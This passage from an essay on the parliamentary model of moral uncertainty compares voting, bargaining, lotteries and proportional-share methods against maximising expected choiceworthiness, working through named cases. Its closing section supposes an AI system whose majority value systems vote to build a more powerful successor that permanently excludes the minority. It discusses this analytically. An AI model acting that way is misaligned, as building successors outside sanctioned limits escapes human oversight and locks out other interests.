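The size of the decision may explain some of the disagreement. Heitzig and Simmons say that lotteries are fair because power evens out over many decisions. Few people would toss a coin to decide which of two newlyweds should rule the household, but it would be better to toss one for each everyday decision, since less is at stake each time and both will win some. By that standard, a real lottery is easier to defend for Kira's dinners than for Trolley, where the decision is irreversible and George gains nothing from power evening out over many decisions.

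Kaczmarek and colleagues' second version removes the random draw, but the representatives still bargain as if a lottery will decide. If they agree on one course of action regardless of who wins, you take it. Otherwise you take the option with the highest probability of winning once their contracts are taken into account, and if several options tie, any of them is permissible. In Trolley, this means you leave George alone.

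This is essentially Newberry and Ord's pretended lottery with an explicit model of the bargaining, and it has the same weaknesses. It selects B in Mining Safari at 80 per cent credence and X in Harras's example.

Kaczmarek and colleagues consider the objection that the second version is ad hoc because it builds a model of bargaining and then departs from the model's result. They reply that a theory of appropriate action should recommend a concrete plan, and only the second version does.

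The reply explains why someone might want a definite answer, but it seems incomplete. "Draw one of ten tickets and push George if it is number one" is also a concrete plan, however repugnant. And even if the parliament must name a single option, the most probable one need not be the best choice. In Harras's example, most delegates would do almost anything to avoid the most probable option. Kaczmarek and colleagues leave open which version is more plausible.

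### The voting cycle

Counting votes also creates a problem of consistency. Newberry and Ord describe three equally credible theories that rank three options as follows.

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Worst | C | A | B |

Between A and B, theories 1 and 3 prefer A, so A wins with two-thirds of the votes. Between B and C, theories 1 and 2 prefer B. Between C and A, theories 2 and 3 prefer C. The parliament therefore judges A more appropriate than B, B more appropriate than C, and C more appropriate than A. This is the Condorcet paradox. Bargaining cannot prevent it when the parliament makes each choice separately, because the delegates have nothing to trade when there are only two options.

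The cycle weakens the proposal to allow only two-option votes. If the parliament first compares A with B and then puts the winner against C, C wins. If it starts with B and C, A wins, and if it starts with C and A, B wins. Whoever sets the order of the votes therefore chooses the outcome, even though the person's moral beliefs stay the same.

Newberry and Ord call this kind of inconsistency a major theoretical defect and note that my favourite option also has it. They also think it is almost unavoidable for a method that avoids fanaticism. They cite the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who showed that every approach to factual uncertainty has at least one of three faults: it lets tiny chances of huge payoffs dominate, it rules out small risks that are worth taking for much larger gains, or it can produce circular preferences. If the result carries over to moral uncertainty, a rival method that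 avoids cycles will have one of the other two faults, so the cycle is a weaker reason to prefer the rival.

Kaczmarek and colleagues' second version still produces the cycle, since it also takes the option with a two-thirds chance in each pair. A real lottery avoids the cycle because no option counts as more appropriate than another. A has a two-thirds chance against B, B against C, and C against A. Someone who wants to know whether to do A or B gets those odds and the result of a draw, but no settled answer.

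## Bundling decisions, and how rival methods compare

Delegates can give up a vote on an issue that matters little to them in exchange for a vote on one that matters a lot, but only if both issues are before the parliament together. The result can therefore depend on how many decisions the parliament is given at once.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate this with a case called Two Binary Choices. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to efforts to reduce the risk of human extinction. She splits her credence evenly between total utilitarianism and a common-sense morality. On the utilitarian view, it is slightly better to kill one person than to let two die, and much better to spend the money on reducing extinction risk. On the common-sense view, it is slightly better to help the homeless and much worse to kill. The table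 gives the value of each combination, first on the utilitarian view and then on the common-sense view.

| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Support homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If the parliament takes the choices one at a time, the delegates have nothing to trade, and each choice is decided by an even lottery. Together the two lotteries have an expected value of 0 on both views. There is a one in four chance that Jenny kills someone and also gives the money to the homeless, a combination worth −9 on both views. Counting votes instead of drawing lots does not help, because both votes are tied.

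If the parliament considers both choices together, the utilitarian delegates can agree to let two people die in return for votes to fund extinction risk mitigation. Compared with the lotteries, each side gives up 0.5 on its minor issue and gains 9.5 on its major one. This trade is the Nash bargaining solution and is worth 9 on both views.

Trades like this can also help a minority. In an example from *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, theory 1 has two-thirds of the credence and theory 2 has one-third. You will face either a choice between A and B or a choice between C and D, with equal probability. Theory 1 favours A and C, and its delegates care twice as much about the first choice as the second. Theory 2 favours B and D, and its delegates care twice as much about the second choice as the first. If the delegates vote after learning which choice has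 come up, theory 1 has the most votes either way. If they bargain beforehand, the Nash deal gives A all the votes in the first choice and D three-quarters of the votes in the second.

### How much to decide at once

Newberry and Ord argue that if a parliament handles narrow decisions separately, it can recommend a series of choices that every theory ranks below some other series. This happens if Jenny kills one person and supports the homeless. The problem disappears if the parliament meets once to settle every decision of a lifetime, but they think nobody could work out what it would decide.

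Newberry and Ord recommend using common sense and convening the parliament for decisions with non-trivial moral stakes and reasonably well-defined options. This advice is practical, but Jenny can't use it to determine whether she faces one decision or two. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think any way of dividing up decisions looks arbitrary, except the impractical lifetime version.

Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree, and propose that the options should be all the plans you can decide on now. Jenny can decide now what to do about both the killing and the money, so she should bundle them. She cannot decide now on a complete plan for the rest of her life, so she need not consider one. This seems less arbitrary than relying on common sense, but it is odd that two people with the same beliefs and the same choices ahead of them may get different answers if one is better at planning. The proposal also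 doesn't help Jenny if the question of the donation comes up unexpectedly a year after the killing.

Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* handles choices at different times by letting theories make contracts about the future. In one example, two equally credible theories each control half of a budget of 100 units now and half of another 100 later. Theory 1 has a high-value use for money only in the first period, and theory 2 only in the second. The result is worth 750 on each theory if each spends its own half both times, but 1,100 on each if theory 1 gets all of the first budget and theory 2 all of the second.

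Your evidence and credences may change between the two periods. To handle this, Lloyd considers what the theories would have agreed to if you had always had your present evidence and credences. This prevents a theory you have abandoned from benefiting from an earlier agreement. However, it requires you to reconstruct the bargaining over every choice you have faced so far.

Maximising expected choiceworthiness gives Jenny the same answer without any bundling. On the numbers in the table, killing one person is better by 1 on the utilitarian view and worse by 19 on the common-sense view, so letting two die is better by 9 on average. Reducing extinction risk is also better than supporting the homeless by 9 on average. If the theories agree that two issues are independent, adding up the values separately or together gives the same result.

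However, this assumes that the two views share a scale. If you rescale the views for each decision, as Lockhart proposed, both of Jenny's choices become ties, just as they do in a parliament that decides them separately. Bundling is therefore a problem for some versions of maximising expected choiceworthiness too.

### Fanaticism

The parliament's main advantage over maximising expected choiceworthiness is that it resists fanaticism. In a case from Kaczmarek and colleagues, you can give to a charity that will save a child from malaria or to one that claims to save a soul from eternal damnation. You have almost no credence in the religion behind the second charity.

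Suppose your credence in that religion is one in a thousand and, according to it, saving a soul is worth a million lives. The expected choiceworthiness of saving the soul is then about a thousand times that of saving the child. In a parliament of 1,000 delegates, the religion has one delegate, and it would still have one if a soul were worth a trillion lives.

Bargaining does not guarantee this protection. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that a theory with very little credence can still determine the outcome if failing to reach a deal would be disastrous according to the more probable theory and almost harmless according to the other. The danger depends on the disagreement point, which is what happens if there is no deal. Using random dictator as the disagreement point removes the danger in a choice between two options. A theory with 1 per cent credence can then get at most a 1 per cent chance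 of its preferred option, because any deal that raised that chance would be worse for the other theory than no deal.

The parliament also does nothing about fanaticism within a theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects are not sentient but decides to devote her life to them because about 10 billion billion are alive at any time. Whether insects are sentient looks like a question of fact. If it is, every delegate whose theory gives weight to all sentient creatures may, like Heiyau, multiply the small chance that insects are sentient by their vast number. A parliament full of delegates who do this will vote to prioritize insects.

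Newberry and Ord regard accepting the voting cycle as almost necessary for avoiding fanaticism. It is not strictly necessary, because Beckstead's result also leaves room for methods that are too timid about small risks, and they recommend exploring timid approaches to moral uncertainty. Some philosophers also doubt that fanaticism is a mistake. If they are right, avoiding it would be no reason to accept the cycle.

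### Finding a compromise

Newberry and Ord also argue that a parliament can find compromises that maximising expected choiceworthiness misses. They imagine two options, each excellent on one theory and "barely conscionable" on the other. Most people would want something in between.

If you plot options by their choiceworthiness under two theories, options with equal expected choiceworthiness lie on a straight line. An in-between option below the line joining the two extremes can never have the highest expected choiceworthiness, whatever your credences and however you compare the theories. An in-between option above that line can have the highest, but only for a narrow range of credences and comparisons.

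A numerical example, which is not from their paper, shows how far the argument goes.

| Option | Value on theory 1 | Value on theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 10 |
| C | 6 | 6 |

If your credence in theory 1 is p, the expected choiceworthiness of A is 1 + 9p, that of B is 10 − 9p and that of C is 6, so C is the best option if p is between 4/9 and 5/9. In the parliament, the lottery without a deal is worth 1 + 9p to theory 1's delegates and 10 − 9p to theory 2's, so both sides accept C outright in the same range.

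The ranges match only on these scales. If you multiply theory 2's numbers by 100, expected choiceworthiness selects C only when p is between about 98.8 and 99.2 per cent, while the parliament's range does not change. So the parliament is no more open to compromise than expected choiceworthiness in this example, but its openness does not depend on how you compare the theories.

Delegates can also split their votes. At p = 0.7, the Nash deal gives A about 39 votes in 100 and C about 61, so C wins the count, whereas expected choiceworthiness selects A. C gets the most votes whenever p is between about 0.25 and 0.75. This supports Newberry and Ord, although, as in Mining Safari, part of the extra compromise comes from misleading the majority's delegates.

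Now suppose C is worth only 5 on each theory, which puts it below the line. At equal credence, an even lottery between A and B is worth 5.5 to both sides, so delegates who maximise expected value reject C. They reject it at every other credence too, because the lottery is always better than C for at least one side. A parliament could choose this C only if its delegates disliked gambling or its rules prevented lotteries.

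The intuition for a compromise may come from imagining more extreme numbers. If A and B are each barely conscionable on one theory, perhaps they should score −20 on it instead of 1. An even lottery between them is then worth −5 to each side, and both methods select C at equal credence.

### Bargaining without votes

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat the theories purely as bargainers, with no voting. Their version of Nash's formula raises each theory's gain to the power of its credence before multiplying, so more probable theories have more influence. Splitting a theory into identical copies makes no difference, because the copies' credences add up to the original theory's credence.

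Besides its dependence on bundling, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find a problem with how the bargaining method handles risk. James has a fixed budget for charity and does not know how to weigh the relief of poverty against the welfare of animals. Many people in this position want to split the money. Maximising expected choiceworthiness usually means giving it all to one cause, unless each extra pound does less good than the last. The bargaining method can recommend a split even if every pound does equal good. But it ranks a weighted coin toss that sends the whole budget to one cause just as highly, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split would be equally happy to toss a coin.

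In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness, the one that sets the common scale by how widely each theory's values are spread. They thought fanaticism was the most plausible reason to disagree. In the paper published in 2024, they considered it an open question which of the two was superior.

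The parliament handles James's problem worse than bargaining does. Suppose his credence is 60 per cent in a theory that favours the poor and 40 per cent in one that favours animals, and every pound does equal good. No split is better for both sides than the lottery, so the delegates have no reason to make a deal, and they vote for their favourites. But the lottery is only pretended. The option with the most votes wins, so the poor get the whole budget.

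### Giving each theory a share

Lloyd's property rights theory avoids this result by dividing your money and time before bargaining starts. Each theory owns a share in proportion to your credence in it, and its representative can spend that share as she likes or trade with the others. Plant (2022) independently arrived at a similar idea in *Wheeling and dealing*, and Lloyd, Plant and Kaczmarek then developed the idea into the moral marketplace theory.

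The simplest case is Torn Up, in which Jane is giving away her fortune. According to one theory, she should fund deworming pills for children abroad, and according to another, she should support local soup kitchens. Suppose she has 60 per cent credence in the first and 40 per cent in the second. Neither side has anything to gain from a trade, so 60 per cent of the money goes to deworming and 40 per cent to soup kitchens.

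Kaczmarek and colleagues compare this with maximising expected choiceworthiness. If each theory values its own cause five times as highly as the other cause, and the theories' values are on the same scale, spending d per cent of the fortune on deworming has an expected choiceworthiness of 260 + 0.8d. This is highest when d is 100, so maximising it gives the soup kitchens nothing.

The marketplace does not always split the money. In the Procreation case, Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism, on which it is good to create happy people, and anti-natalism, on which creating people is gravely wrong. She can fund a fertility programme, a contraception programme or bed nets against malaria.

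| Use of the whole budget | Value on total utilitarianism | Value on anti-natalism |
|---|---|---|
| Fertility | 10 | −10 |
| Contraception | −10 | 10 |
| Bed nets | 3 | 3 |

If each side spends its half on its favourite programme, the effects cancel out and the result is worth 0 on both theories. Spending everything on bed nets is worth 3 on both, and this is the Nash bargaining solution. As in the parliament, the deal has to be binding.

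Proportional chances voting would lead to the same deal, because an even lottery between the two programmes is also worth 0 on both theories. Maximising expected choiceworthiness also selects bed nets on these scales. Multiplying the anti-natalist numbers by ten leaves the bargain unchanged, but maximising expected choiceworthiness then selects contraception, which averages 45 compared with 16.5 for bed nets.

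Giving each theory a share of the resources also limits how much it can demand. Plant considers someone with 10 per cent credence in Singer's view that people in rich countries should give away much of their resources, and 90 per cent in common-sense views on which such giving is admirable but optional. Maximising expected choiceworthiness seems to require the large donation, because giving might be obligatory and isn't wrong on any of these views. In Plant's marketplace, Singer's view controls only a tenth of the money, so the person gives away roughly a tenth.

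Both theories work less well when there is nothing to divide. Plant gives the example of a diner with 40 per cent credence that eating factory-farmed meat is seriously wrong. Serving 60 per cent of the usual meat would be a poor compromise, because eating it would still be seriously wrong on one view and hardly any better on the other. Plant suggests that the diner should order the salad and that the more permissive view should get something in return later, such as more charity work. That again raises the question of which decisions to bundle. If no trade is available, Lloyd falls back on a lottery weighted by credence.

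Lloyd shows that the lottery and the proportional split are consistent with each other. Suppose a budget comes in indivisible units, and you draw lots separately for each one. With a single unit, a theory with 60 per cent credence gets either everything or nothing. With 100 units, it has about a 95 per cent chance of controlling between 50 and 70 of them. With 10,000, it has about the same chance of controlling between 59 and 61 per cent of them. The more finely you divide the budget, the closer the result comes to a proportional split.

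A parliament that held a real lottery for each pound would come close to the same split. With a pretended lottery, the 60 per cent theory would win the count for every pound and so get all the money, however finely it was divided.

Lloyd also replaces Nash's formula, which needs numbers that some moral theories cannot supply. Each representative ranks the deals that are better than no deal for everyone and that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off. The representatives then name deals in order, each starting with her favourite, until there is a deal that all of them have named. This could accommodate an absolute ban like No Pork. However, when the possible deals form a continuous range, the result depends on how you measure the range, and Lloyd has to assume that one way is correct.

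### Parliaments inside AI systems

Participants in the 2014 discussion also considered building an AI system whose values come from a collection of value systems that vote. One described a problem discussed at two workshops in Boston. If the system is about to build a more powerful successor, a majority of its value systems could vote for one that represents only them, and the minority would permanently lose its influence. The workshops found no voting rule that reliably prevented this. The alternative was a special rule for building successors, but it is hard to define a successor without leaving loopholes.

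Another participant thought belief in a lottery might help. Before the delegates knew which proposals would come up, each would have a reason to promise not to vote for a successor that excluded others. But some might refuse if they expected a chance to shut out their opponents first.

Without such a promise, the pretend lottery would let a bloc of 51 delegates permanently exclude the other 49. A real lottery would give the smaller bloc a 49 per cent chance of excluding the larger one.
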